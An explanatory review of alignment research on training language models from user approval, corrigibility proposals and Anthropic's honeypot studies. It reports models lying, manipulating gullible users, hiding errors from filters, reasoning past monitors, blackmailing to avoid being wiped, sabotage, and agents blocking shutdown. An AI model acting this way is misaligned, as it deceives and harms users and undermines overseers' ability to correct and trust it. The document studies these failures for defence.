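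The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that its developers had already trained to be safe, then repeated four steps.

1. The current model talks to simulated users for one or two exchanges.
2. Another language model, playing the user, rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The model trains on both groups with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt.

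Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. A chef who had once overdosed asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model called it a great idea. Another trained model suggested to a transplant patient that skipping one dose of medication probably wouldn't matter much. The booking model claimed to have reserved a table even though the error message included an instruction not to give false information.

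Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. In exploratory runs with longer conversations, of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm didn't clearly increase.

Some of what the models learned carried over to other settings. Before training, simulated users rated the model 2.91 on average for bookings. After training only on risky advice, its rating for bookings rose to 7.68 because it had begun to lie about them. This was close to the 8.28 of a model trained on bookings. By the definition used here, that looks more like a preference for pleasing people than a set of memorised replies. But training on bookings didn't raise the ratings for therapy, so the tendency doesn't always generalise.

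### Singling out 2% of users

Williams and colleagues then changed the mix of simulated therapy users so that most were ordinary people who preferred honest help. The model could read notes supposedly taken from earlier conversations, which described gameable users as easily led by the chatbot and the others as independent.

When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to treat them differently from the others. In one test, two versions of the same restaurant owner sent an identical message about losing his temper. The model offered to help the independent version find the causes. It told the other version, whose notes described him as open to suggestion, to yell at his staff and family more often.

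The average ratings show how easily a developer could miss this:

| Training | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| 2% of users gameable | 6.50 | 7.14 |
| All users gameable | 8.61 | 1.42 |

Training on a population in which 2% of users are gameable raises the average rating from 6.74 to 7.13. Almost nine-tenths of that rise comes from the other 98% of users, so a chart of user satisfaction would show the product getting slightly better for nearly everyone.

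However, the notes made the task easy because they almost explicitly identified the gameable users. In follow-up experiments, Williams and colleagues weakened the clue but made 50% of users gameable. The model learned to use even an arbitrary clue, where gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. It learned this faster than it had learned from descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" initially made it more cautious.

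The model made more mistakes when the only clues were subtle differences in wording or the user's second message. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. A signal about four times as common among gameable users is far short of the 59 times needed in the example above. The follow-ups therefore don't show that a model could find a 2% minority from subtle clues alone.

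### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues found that continuing safety training while training on user feedback did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. They mixed in two public sets of safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs.

Therapy training with added safety data made the model look safer on standard tests. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a test sentence would be toxic fell from 12% before any training to 4% afterwards. Without safety data, the model trained on simulated users of whom 2% were gameable scored about the same as the original model on tests of toxicity and sycophancy. These tests don't contain the notes that trigger the harmful behaviour, so they are unlikely to reveal it.

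The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the outright lies but led to manipulation that was harder to spot. When a user wondered whether subtitles at a film festival would be tiring and the booking tool failed, the model trained on the filtered conversations didn't mention the error. It agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first.

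For example, if lying were rated 9, stalling 6 and admitting the error 3, a judge that removed only the lies would leave stalling as the highest-rated response, and training would move towards it. The judge in this experiment could see the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception, but it still missed many of these cases.

The filter failed differently in the therapy and politics settings. The judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned from borderline ones that passed and then produced worse replies than any it had trained on. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses several of these settings and adds ordinary users, where the originals had only gameable ones. It concludes that safety training can increase or reduce the harm, depending on how the environment is designed.

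Reading the model's reasoning may not help much in detecting manipulation. When Williams and colleagues gave a trained model a private scratchpad, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case it reasoned that a man needed methamphetamine to keep his job. A monitor looking for openly hostile plans would miss most of this reasoning, although a few examples were explicit about exploiting the user. The instructions also pushed the model very hard to explain its motives, and such explanations may not describe what produced the reply.

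### What built-in weaknesses can show

Williams and colleagues wrote the weakness into their simulated users, so the high ratings for bad advice were expected. The informative result is that a simple training method turned a safe model, within a few rounds, into one that exploited this weakness and targeted the users who had it. The experiments can't show how many real users could be manipulated this way, or how reliably a model could identify them from their chat histories.

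Williams and colleagues reply that a small fraction of such users is enough. The fraction is surely above zero, since people in the recorded chats praised a model for answering requests it should have refused. But simulated users' approval may be unusually easy to win. In *PRISM-X*, simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real people were less so. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation over 1,000 simulated scenarios, also warns that its users may not resist manipulation in the ways real people do.

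There is some evidence that people are susceptible to manipulation. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) studied 120 participants and found that manipulative framing significantly changed their behaviour. Appeals to authority had the strongest effect, and participants took longest to recover from them. These results don't show whether training on approval would produce such appeals.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes a model's propensity to manipulate from its efficacy, meaning whether the manipulation changes people's beliefs or actions. It measures both in experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India. Williams and colleagues measured propensity, but because their users were simulated, their results can't establish efficacy.

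Most tests of stronger models have not involved training them on user approval. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading models without further training and found that the most extreme rates of manipulation occurred only when prompts explicitly permitted it. After its training, the small therapy model recommended methamphetamine without such permission, even though it was instructed to help its patient. A leading model that behaves well when prompted could therefore still become more manipulative if its developer trained it on user approval, but the experiments with models of up to 27 billion parameters don't show how much more.

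### Customers, voters and readers

Approval can also come from an audience choosing between competitors. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each message, they gave the model a real product description, candidate biography or news article and told it to stay truthful.

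For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people with different life stories, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The simpler of two methods then trained the model to imitate the message the majority chose, along with the reasoning that had led to it. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict each audience member's thoughts about the messages. The audience never saw the product description or the article, so it had no direct way to penalise a false claim.

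These results are for text feedback. GPT-4o checked the messages against the original facts, and the win rate is against the same model before training.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3 | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama 3.1 | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen3 | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama 3.1 | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
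| Social media | Qwen3 | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama 3.1 | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and Llama became more accurate on social media. The clearest increase is in Qwen's posts, where misleading messages nearly tripled. In one post, Qwen changed an article's "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80. In a sales example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material.

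Training also raised the share of campaign statements that GPT-4o labelled populist, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly more common, but stayed below 2%.

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised deception by only 5.7%. The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches in every 1,000, which is less than the count typically varied when GPT-4o rechecked the untrained model's pitches. The abstract's election figures also come from two different models. Its social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model and training method.

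El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The models still won more often, and populism and misleading sales claims still rose on average. Election disinformation didn't rise on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Some of the harm therefore depends on the simulated audience.

The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. They compared pairs of pitches, and in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%) they said they would be more likely to buy after reading the trained Llama's version. That is close to its win rate with simulated users. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches were labelled misleading, so most of its advantage must have come from something other than deception, such as style. El and Zou also note that real customers can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims, which might reduce the incentive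 to make them.

### Judging with hindsight

A customer is harder to mislead about a product after using it for a month. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to change the reward. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what the user does after the conversation and how that turns out. The evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating.

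Suppose a user wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on sale has it. If the chatbot says that one does, the user buys it and rates the conversation 5 out of 5. If the chatbot tells the truth, the user buys nothing and rates it 3. Immediate ratings therefore reward the lie. If the user instead rates the conversation after learning that the television isn't 8K, the lie gets a 1, and telling the truth gets a higher rating.

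In simplified notation, let *s* be the facts, such as the television's resolution, and *z* the user's state of mind after the conversation. *U*(*s*, *z*) is the value to the user of what follows. The two kinds of rating estimate

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}[U(s,z)]$$

Here *b* is the user's belief about the facts, and the chatbot can change *b* by changing *z*. The simulator's belief, *w*, doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot can still influence *z*, and so what the user does, but it gets a higher reward only if the simulated consequences are better.

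This holds even if the simulator makes mistakes. If it wrongly shows an 8K picture 20% of the time, the lie earns 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, still less than 3, and a more convincing lie earns no more. The simulator would have to be wrong more than half the time for the lie to earn more than 3. But as with any simulated user, a chatbot could still learn to exploit the simulator's errors by recommending whatever the simulator consistently overrates.

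Liang and colleagues tested the method with shopping, restaurant and course advice. In the shopping task, true utility is −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the user's requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable purchase scores up to 1, depending on how close it is to the cheapest suitable price. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained with PPO, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

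| Feedback | User's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced almost perfect ratings but very bad purchases. Even the small model's less accurate simulations fixed most of the problem. The effects extended beyond shopping. On one question-answering test of false claims, Llama 3's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback, but was 58% after training with hindsight.

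In the human study, 200 people each shopped with one of two versions of Llama 3, learned whether anything they bought met the requirement they were given, and then rated the chatbot again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who would return the item | 64% | 23% |

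The first ratings were almost identical, so a thumbs-up button at the end of the conversation would not have distinguished a chatbot that misled people from one that helped them. The study is good evidence that the training improved advice for real people. The test conditions were favourable, though, because the purchases were hypothetical, the chatbot's answers were prepared in advance, and a single fact determined whether a purchase had been a mistake.

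The method also has to simulate far enough ahead. With a discount of γ, and rewards at each step that can differ by at most Δ, stopping after *N* steps can misstate the difference between two policies by up to

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 and Δ = 1, this is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The simulated patient who skipped their transplant medication felt wonderful the same day, so a short simulation would have made the advice look good. Liang and colleagues accept that complex, multi-stage consequences will need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

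A longer simulation doesn't help if the conversation changes what the user wants. The theory assumes that a conversation can change the user's predictions but not their preferences. If a chatbot talks someone into a more extreme political view, that person may be glad years later to have changed their mind and give the chatbot a high rating.

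## A proposal to train deference from examples of agents and principals

If a chatbot changes what people want, their later approval also becomes a less reliable check on it. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes training an AI whose only goal is to keep people able to correct it. He described the idea in "Corrigibility as Singular Target", a 2024 series of essays that opens with *0. CAST*. The training data would include many written scenes between an agent and its principal.

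### What Harms means by corrigibility

In Harms's definition, a corrigible agent treats itself as a tool that may have flaws and focuses on keeping its principal able to find and fix them. Besides letting people switch it off, it reports a broken off switch before anyone asks and prefers actions that people can see, understand and undo.

Harms argues that obedience follows from this definition. If the principal asks for pictures of cats, the request corrects a mistake in the agent's behaviour, namely that it isn't drawing cats. An agent that ignored the request would take away some of the principal's power to correct it.

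But the agent doesn't try to give the principal whatever they would want. Suppose an action is worth 100 to the principal if it works, but has a 40% chance of an irreversible failure worth −100, and the agent has no time to ask. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so an assistant that maximised the principal's expected reward, as in an assistance game, would go ahead. Harms's agent would do nothing, because nobody had approved the risk.

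The principal here is usually someone other than the user. Harms likes to picture a small group, perhaps five people whom governments have selected for being wise, benevolent and stable, but doesn't trust governments to make that choice. The agent would help ordinary users only because its principal had told it to.

### Why corrigibility would be the only goal

Almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gather resources, stay switched on and resist retraining, because it can't pursue the goal once people have switched it off or retrained it to want something else. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. According to *0. CAST*, corrigibility is almost the only useful goal that doesn't lead an agent to protect itself.

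Adding a second goal can bring the problem back. Suppose a developer trains a model to be both corrigible and kind, and the model's idea of kindness puts too much weight on cheerfulness. If the model reports this flaw, the developer will retrain it. With invented numbers, reporting might score +3 for corrigibility and −5 for the model's version of kindness, since the retrained model would spread less cheer. The total is −2, so the model doesn't report the flaw, though a model trained only for corrigibility would.

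The drawback is that the agent has no morals of its own. In one of Harms's scenes, a principal orders the agent to kill a burglar. The agent warns that nobody can undo this and suggests disabling the burglar instead, but it obeys when the principal insists, and Harms counts this as correct. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes certifying the people who act as principals and adding technical limits on some harmful actions, whatever the principal orders. Those limits would presumably have to be outside the model, because training the model to follow them would give it the second goal that Harms wants to avoid.

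Harms thinks misuse is probably the plan's greatest flaw. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Harms called the plan "extremely dangerous" and argued that slowing AI research would be much wiser.

### Turning a scene into a training item

In another scene, the agent is painting the principal's car when the principal tells it to shut down. Stopping instantly might spill paint, so the agent starts putting the brushes away and asks whether to finish doing so. The principal agrees, and the agent tidies up and shuts down. A developer could turn this into a training item (the wording and the rewards are invented):

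| Part of the item | Text | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | You are painting your principal's car. A tin is open and the brush is wet. Your principal tells you to shut down. | – |
| Preferred reply | "Should I stop now, or put the paint away first?" | 1 |
| Tempting wrong reply | "I'll finish this door so that the colour dries evenly, and then I'll shut down." | 0 |

If the model asks the question in only some of its attempts, GRPO makes asking more likely. Word overlap would again be a poor reward, because "I'll put the paint away first" shares many words with the preferred reply but doesn't leave the decision to the principal.

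Many raters would like the wrong reply because it is helpful, polite and better for the car. An item like this separates deference from helpfulness, which ordinary training data rarely does.

A single example could still teach the model to answer every shutdown order with a question. In a companion scene, the agent has no task that could cause a mess. It considers warning the principal about the effects of shutting down, decides that the principal already understands them, and stops without protest. Training on both scenes would penalise both a policy that always asks and one that never does.

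Developers can't easily collect such scenes from life. Harms thinks people are almost never purely corrigible, and that it would be unhealthy for one person to be so toward another. The Playhouse and WildChat recordings show people and assistants doing ordinary work, but someone would have to invent most demonstrations of a purely corrigible agent.

### From predicting the agent to being it

In the training process that Harms sketches, a model first learns to predict ordinary text or video. Developers then add a reward for agreeing with the examples, while the ordinary prediction training continues:

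$$\text{loss} = -\log \pi(\text{text}) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[m(a, a^*)\big]$$

Here *a\** is what the corrigible agent does in the example, *m* measures how well the model's own action agrees with it, and λ sets the weight of this reward. At this stage the model is predicting what a corrigible character would do. Once developers let the model's output control something, such as a figure in Minecraft, that prediction becomes the model's own action.

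Researchers would then give the model slightly less familiar tasks and look for the smallest examples of incorrigible behaviour. They would add each example to the training data, paired with the right response, and retrain the model. This resembles DAgger, with researchers deciding what the agent should have done. They would increase the model's intelligence only in small steps, in a closed laboratory, and stop whenever something looked wrong.

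Potham and Harms turned this outline into a research agenda with four stages.

1. Compare training methods, including cloning the examples, preference training and attacks designed to provoke incorrigible behaviour. Also compare ways of telling the model who its principal is and what that principal wants.
2. Repeat the successful methods on models from 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and check whether corrigibility survives further training in other skills.
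3. Have the principal tell the model how to treat other people, for example to be honest and harmless with users. Then give it a new order that conflicts with the first, and see whether it follows the new one.
4. Test whether it accepts shutdown and changes to its goals, whether it only pretends to comply, and what it does when disobedience seems to offer an advantage or its principals disagree.

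An appendix contains a short quiz and about forty scenes, roughly three-quarters of which are labelled as correct behaviour. It uses the unfamiliar word "anapartistic" instead of "corrigible", because language models associate "corrigible" with ethical reasoning and with balancing many people's interests.

One of the proposed methods would take its reward from a formula instead of examples. Harms had suggested measuring how much a person's actions influence what happens, and later found that the formula could reward a catastrophe. In simplified form it is

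$$\text{power} = \mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[\,v(f(v',v)) - v(f(v',v'))\,\big]$$

where *v* and *v′* are two randomly drawn sets of values. The AI chooses *f*, which gives the outcome when a person holds the first set of values and acts on the second. Suppose people value either tea or coffee, with equal probability. The right drink is worth 1, the wrong one 0 and a ruined world −10. An AI that always serves the drink a person asks for scores 0.5 on average. An AI that does so only when people ask for the drink they don't want, and ruins the world when they ask for the one they do, scores 5.5. Real people mostly ask for what they want, so the second AI would ruin the world. Harms has withdrawn the formula and keeps it as a cautionary tale. The examples don't depend on it, but the episode shows how hard it is to state the supposedly simple concept exactly.

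### Whether the concept is simple

Harms first argues that corrigibility is much simpler than human values, so training has a better chance of getting it roughly right. To train a good agent, a developer would have to convey everything people care about, whereas a corrigible agent can leave its principal to judge what matters. Harms also expects people to agree on how a corrigible agent should behave in ordinary cases.

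Some readers of the series thought the scenes looked more like a list of separate good habits than a single idea. Another objection is that obeying people well requires understanding everything they might want, which would bring back all the complexity. Harms replies that obedience is a consequence of corrigibility, not part of its definition, so training doesn't have to build that complexity into the goal.

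Potham and Harms's quiz partly supports the first objection. In one item, an AI that controls traffic lights finds a faster plan that might make residential streets noisier. The correct answer is to carry out the plan and tell the operators, not to ask them first. In another, a trading AI finds a profitable security hole, and the correct answer is to ask its owner what to do. The answers may differ because noise is easier to reverse than a crime. But closing a refrigerator door without asking also counts as correct, while buying the principal's favourite groceries doesn't. Each answer is defensible, but a learner could find several rules that fit them all.

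Harms accepts that corrigibility has hard cases but compares it to the concept of a lake, which is simple even though nobody can say exactly where every lake ends. The claim that corrigibility is simple is at least testable. If small models can learn the concept from examples and apply it to new cases, it probably is simple.

### Whether examples can teach it

Even a simple concept may be hard to learn from stories, and Harms warns against training on these stories alone, because they are meant to illustrate the goal and many are deliberately strange. A real training set would have to be deeper and better, and prioritise more straightforward examples. Harms expects a model to memorise responses at first, then pick up a mixture of habits, and combine them into a single goal only with luck. Searching for failures and retraining is supposed to correct the remaining faults.

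OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) also provides direct evidence for caution, reporting that training on documents about well-behaved AIs made little difference in realistic tests.

Learning to be competent may also work against corrigibility. An agent that learns to finish difficult tasks will learn to protect itself from damage, which is useful even to its principal. If the habit spreads from avoiding power surges to avoiding retraining, the agent becomes less corrigible as it becomes more capable. Harms thinks this may be the best argument against the proposal, but notes that nobody had published a demonstration of it. An agent might instead learn to make an exception for its principal.

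A model could also learn to act corrigible without being corrigible. Harms answers that a good enough performance would still be useful, because an actor playing a corrigible agent should, if asked, write a working plan to replace itself with a truly corrigible one. This is plausible for a moderately capable model with no strong aims of its own. Harms concedes that a vastly superintelligent actor with long-term aims would probably prevent anyone from asking.

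### Whether a nearly corrigible agent helps with repairs

The hope that people can fix whatever training gets wrong is older than Harms's proposal. Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) describes agents that act on an overseer's short-term preferences. Such an agent predicts how happy the overseer would be with each possible action and picks the one with the highest prediction. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent switches off because that is what the overseer wants at that moment.

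This differs from rewarding a chatbot based on the user's rating after the conversation. In the broken calendar example, the user rated "Done, it's on this Thursday" highly because they didn't know it was false. An overseer who considered the same reply in advance, knowing that the meeting hadn't moved, would object. Christiano thinks such objections are easy to predict, since an agent needs little knowledge of people to know that they dislike lies and want the off button to work.

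Christiano then argues that small errors tend to shrink. An agent that understands its overseer's preferences only roughly still knows that the overseer would like it to understand them better, so it helps to improve its understanding. Christiano calls the range of slightly wrong agents that improve in this way a "broad basin of attraction". An agent that defers only because it shares a person's long-term values lacks this safety margin, because a small difference in values can turn it against that person.

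Harms adopts the idea of the basin but disagrees with Christiano about how to get into it. *0. CAST* argues that training an agent to satisfy people's immediate preferences won't automatically make it corrigible, because an agent that has misunderstood those preferences may judge that people will be happier if it hides the misunderstanding. Harms would therefore make correction itself the goal. Christiano doubted that anyone could specify corrigibility in a simple and useful way, and put the chance of finding a clean concept at about 50–50. He also warned that learned corrigibility doesn't by itself prevent a model from failing in unfamiliar situations.

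*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* develops that last problem into an objection to both versions. It compares developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon reveal every leak, but not what a storm will do. Suppose a model has 100 faults that show up in tests and 10 that appear only after it has spent years doing research and redesigning itself. If each round of testing removes half of the visible faults, fewer than one is left after seven rounds, but all 10 hidden ones remain.

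The agent's willingness to help doesn't solve this, because the agent can't observe its own future any better than the researchers can. Retraining on each bad example may also remove the symptom without fixing the cause. The essay acknowledges that better tools for inspecting models, and slower training with more tests, would improve the odds, but predicts that those gains will run out quickly, partly because a very capable agent can tell when people are testing it.

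Harms largely accepts this argument and no longer stands by the basin metaphor. An agent can behave almost corrigibly and still need an entirely different design to become fully corrigible, so small fixes may never be enough. Harms now expects tests to stop revealing faults long before the agent is safe, unless researchers develop a much better theory of how such minds work. But Harms still prefers corrigibility as a target, because people have a better chance of recovering if they narrowly miss it than if they narrowly miss good values. This seems reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim than the original one that nearly corrigible agents would gradually become truly corrigible.

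### What anyone has tested

There is very little experimental evidence on the proposal. At the time of the interview with Wiblin, Harms knew of essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers that had tested it.

The nearest published experiment, in Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), uses a different method, which takes an ordinary goal and changes how the agent scores its actions. Suppose finishing a task earns a reward of 10, people have a 50% chance of shutting the agent down before it finishes, and blocking the shutdown reduces the reward by 1. An ordinary agent expects 9 if it blocks the shutdown and 5 if it doesn't, so it blocks the shutdown. Hudson's agent scores each action by the reward it would bring if the agent could reject every shutdown or update without a penalty. Not blocking the shutdown then scores 10 and blocking it scores 9, so the agent doesn't block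 it.

Hudson tried this in two simple grid worlds. In the first, agents with the changed goal usually behaved as intended, while agents almost never did if they were trained in the standard way, given extra reward for accepting updates, or hard-coded to accept them. In the second, a large extra reward worked about as well as Hudson's method. Three language models were also much less incorrigible on a coding task when their prompt described the changed goal, but this doesn't show whether training on examples can give a model that goal.

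Direct tests first received funding in 2026, when Harms was managing a small research fund. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* lists eight grants totalling $132,000, two of them for training language models to be corrigible. Ian Kahn received $35,000 to build a benchmark and fine-tune open models on synthetic data. The benchmark mainly puts a model in realistic simulated situations and has another model score its behaviour. Ben Saudek, an undergraduate, received $3,000 to train a model on examples that separate corrigibility from similar ideas, and to see how far the training generalises.

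Neither project seems to have published results yet. Harms has also suggested comparing a model trained only for corrigibility with one trained for corrigibility and other goals. That comparison would test the central claim most directly, but no one seems to have published one.

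## Anthropic's test of demonstrations against reasons

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is a fuller test of a related idea, that models learn less from examples of good conduct than from the reasons behind it. Anthropic trained Claude models on different kinds of simulated exchange and measured how often each model still misbehaved. Most of the training was supervised training on transcripts, but a few experiments used reinforcement learning.

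### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes chose serious misconduct in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that Kyle, an employee, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude 4 models, threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe.

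A test like this is called a honeypot, because it offers the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues used three, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Averaged over the three, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. The team also used a broader automated assessment of alignment to check whether any improvement extended beyond the honeypots. Anthropic had pretrained the models in these experiments before it published the honeypots, so the pretraining data couldn't have included descriptions of them.

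### A gap in the safety training

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, the training in other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation. They now think the third is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tool use. They suggest that in an unfamiliar situation the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs, and continues the dilemma as if it were a dramatic story.

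One experiment supports this: Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. The effect of the safety training seems to have depended partly on the model playing the character called Claude, although misconduct was still fairly common under that name.

The case against the second cause is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning made their models better behaved, which suggests that it wasn't the source of the problem. But those runs used only environments that reward harmless behaviour, so they can't show what training in coding or other skills would have done.

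### Ten thousand good examples

The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas, so the team had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, keeping only those in which the assistant didn't use the unethical method. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, although every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test.

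An invented case suggests why. Suppose the assistant that schedules Dana's meetings reads that Dana plans to replace it on Thursday, and also finds an email that would embarrass her. It could reply in two ways:

- "Done, the meeting is on Thursday."
- "Done, the meeting is on Thursday. I also came across a private email of yours. I won't use it to keep my place, because replacing me is your decision and threatening you would be wrong."

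Both replies pass the filter. The first could come from an assistant that rejects blackmail, but it could also come from one that never noticed the opportunity or didn't think it would work.

Reinforcement learning with a simple reward, like cloning the plain replies, doesn't favour the reply with the better reason. Kutasov and colleagues describe the plain replies as on-policy. As with the exact-match reward earlier, cloning a policy's own good replies at first pushes it in the same direction as a reward of 1 for good conduct and 0 for misconduct.

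*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a similar failure in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Training on simulated tool-use transcripts made the model leak information more often, and the paper reports that removing the harmful actions from those transcripts made no meaningful difference.

### Adding the reasons

To get replies with more ethical reasoning, the team added an instruction *s* to the scenario *x* while generating each reply, then removed the instruction before training:

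$$a \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid s, x), \qquad \text{then raise } \log \pi(a \mid x)$$

Here π₀ is the model that writes the replies. The trained model learns to reply as if it had received the instruction. The best instruction told the assistant to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about its uncertainty, work transparently within the rules, and voice objections to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people.

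Misconduct fell to about 3% with about the same amount of data, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much. The assistant declined to misbehave in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it more often explained its ethical reasons. These explanations appeared in the visible reply because the team had turned off the model's private reasoning.

This comparison is the main evidence for the claim that reasons matter more than actions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The instruction also asked for honesty, respect for rules and deference to people, so the replies probably differed in the values they expressed as well as in how fully they explained them.

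In a variation that reversed the trick, the team put an instruction to "stop at nothing to achieve your goals" in front of well-behaved replies during training. This reduced misconduct further, presumably because the policy had to change more to make those replies likely after such an instruction.

### Advice about somebody else's dilemma

Training on examples that resemble a test can improve the score without fixing much else. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset that looks quite different from the test, called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In the example above, Dana's colleague might ask whether to use the embarrassing email to stop a reorganisation.

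In one example from the data, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act on more of the network without human approval. The assistant declines to name a threshold. It asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, suggests quick automatic responses for steps that are easy to undo, and recommends that operations staff and executives decide together.

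The team made the dataset in six steps.

1. Split Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how it wants Claude to behave, into sections.
2. Have Claude invent a difficult problem for a user, based on a principle from the constitution.
3. Have Claude write the user's message.
4. Have Claude revise it to sound more like a real person.
5. Generate a reply, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
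6. Show Claude the whole exchange with the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the reply to fit better.

These are the results for Sonnet 4 on the three honeypots:

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the reply | 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
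| Difficult advice | 3 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | Not given | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | Not given | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of simulated dilemmas. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives this result as zero, but the rest of the text implies about 1%. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on the broader assessment, better than both models trained on dilemmas.

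Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the simulated dilemmas, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations quite different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

Leaving out the final rewrite removed nearly all of the benefit, which is a problem for the simplest version of the theory. The unrevised replies were already advice about ethical dilemmas, written by a model instructed to follow the constitution, so they presumably contained plenty of reasons. They lacked only a second attempt with the relevant text in view. The quality of the reasons, or how closely they matched the constitution, seems to have mattered more than whether the replies gave any.

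Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning and rewarded aligned replies. They give no figures for this, so the table is evidence only about supervised training.

### Documents and stories

A model can also learn about good conduct from text that isn't a conversation. In synthetic document training, Claude writes documents that resemble ordinary web pages. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, continues its training on these documents, and a short round of chat training then turns it into an assistant.

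To keep the documents varied, Claude lists about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then divides each into subtypes and writes several documents for each subtype. One subtype is a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Another copy of Claude edits each document, and a last step discards those that conflict with the constitution. Some of the documents criticise the constitution, because a realistic collection would include critics.

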